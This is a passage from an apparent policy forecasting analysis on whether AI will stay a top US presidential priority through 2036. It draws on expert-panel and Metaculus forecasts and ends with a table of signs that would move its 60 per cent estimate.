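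Much of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the Metaculus definition for including robotics while leaving out long independent projects and new scientific ideas. It adds that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI.

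Experts sometimes underestimate how fast AI will progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and AI did so in 2026.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also change a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. On Metaculus, the median date for a weaker form of general AI moved from June 2028 to September 2027 between June and October 2026.

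An early date for AGI makes AI more likely to be a top priority around 2030, but it doesn't settle whether AI will still be one in 2036. Metaculus forecasters expect a government effort towards AGI on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo projects to begin in February 2028, if one begins at all. Apollo lost its rank as a top priority within nine years. But the arrival of AGI would probably give presidents more to deal with, because AGI could be dangerous in a way that a completed Moon landing is not.

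Forecasts of accidents can be used to check the recovery rate in the second illustration. The expert panel gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 50 per cent chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Together these imply a 31 per cent chance by 2035, or about 4 per cent a year. Brandt and Segal found that more than 70 per cent of foreign policy experts considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. But at 4 per cent a year, large accidents could account for only a fifth of a 20 per cent recovery rate. The rest would have to come from new presidents, surprising models and smaller incidents.

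Governments may also act before an accident. In May and June the panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not meet the panel's definition because Anthropic had already released both models, but it suggests that the forecast was not too high.

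### Signs that should change the estimate

Under their main assumptions, the calculations that allow for AI regaining its rank after losing it give 53 to 68 per cent, so 60 per cent is a reasonable starting point for the United States in late 2036. The adjustments in the table are judgements, in percentage points. They shouldn't simply be added together, because several of the events behind them could have the same cause.

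| What to watch | Threshold | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Super Intelligence Force | It stops meeting by the end of 2027 and no body of similar rank replaces it | Down 5 |
| The next president | By the end of April 2029, has neither signed a major AI order nor chaired a meeting on AI | Down 15 |
| The next president | Comes from the other party and gives a cabinet-level official AI as a main job | Up 10 |
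| Technical progress | The best models make no clear gains on tests of real paid work for 18 months | Down 10 |
| Investment | Data-centre spending falls by half and stays there for two years | Down 5, or 15 if progress has also stalled |
| Voters | At least 5 per cent name AI or technology as the top problem in six monthly Gallup polls in a row | Up 5 |
| Serious incidents | An AI failure causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the president is still leading the response six months later | Up 10 |
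| Relations with China | Leaders leave AI off the agenda at two summits in a row | Down 5 |
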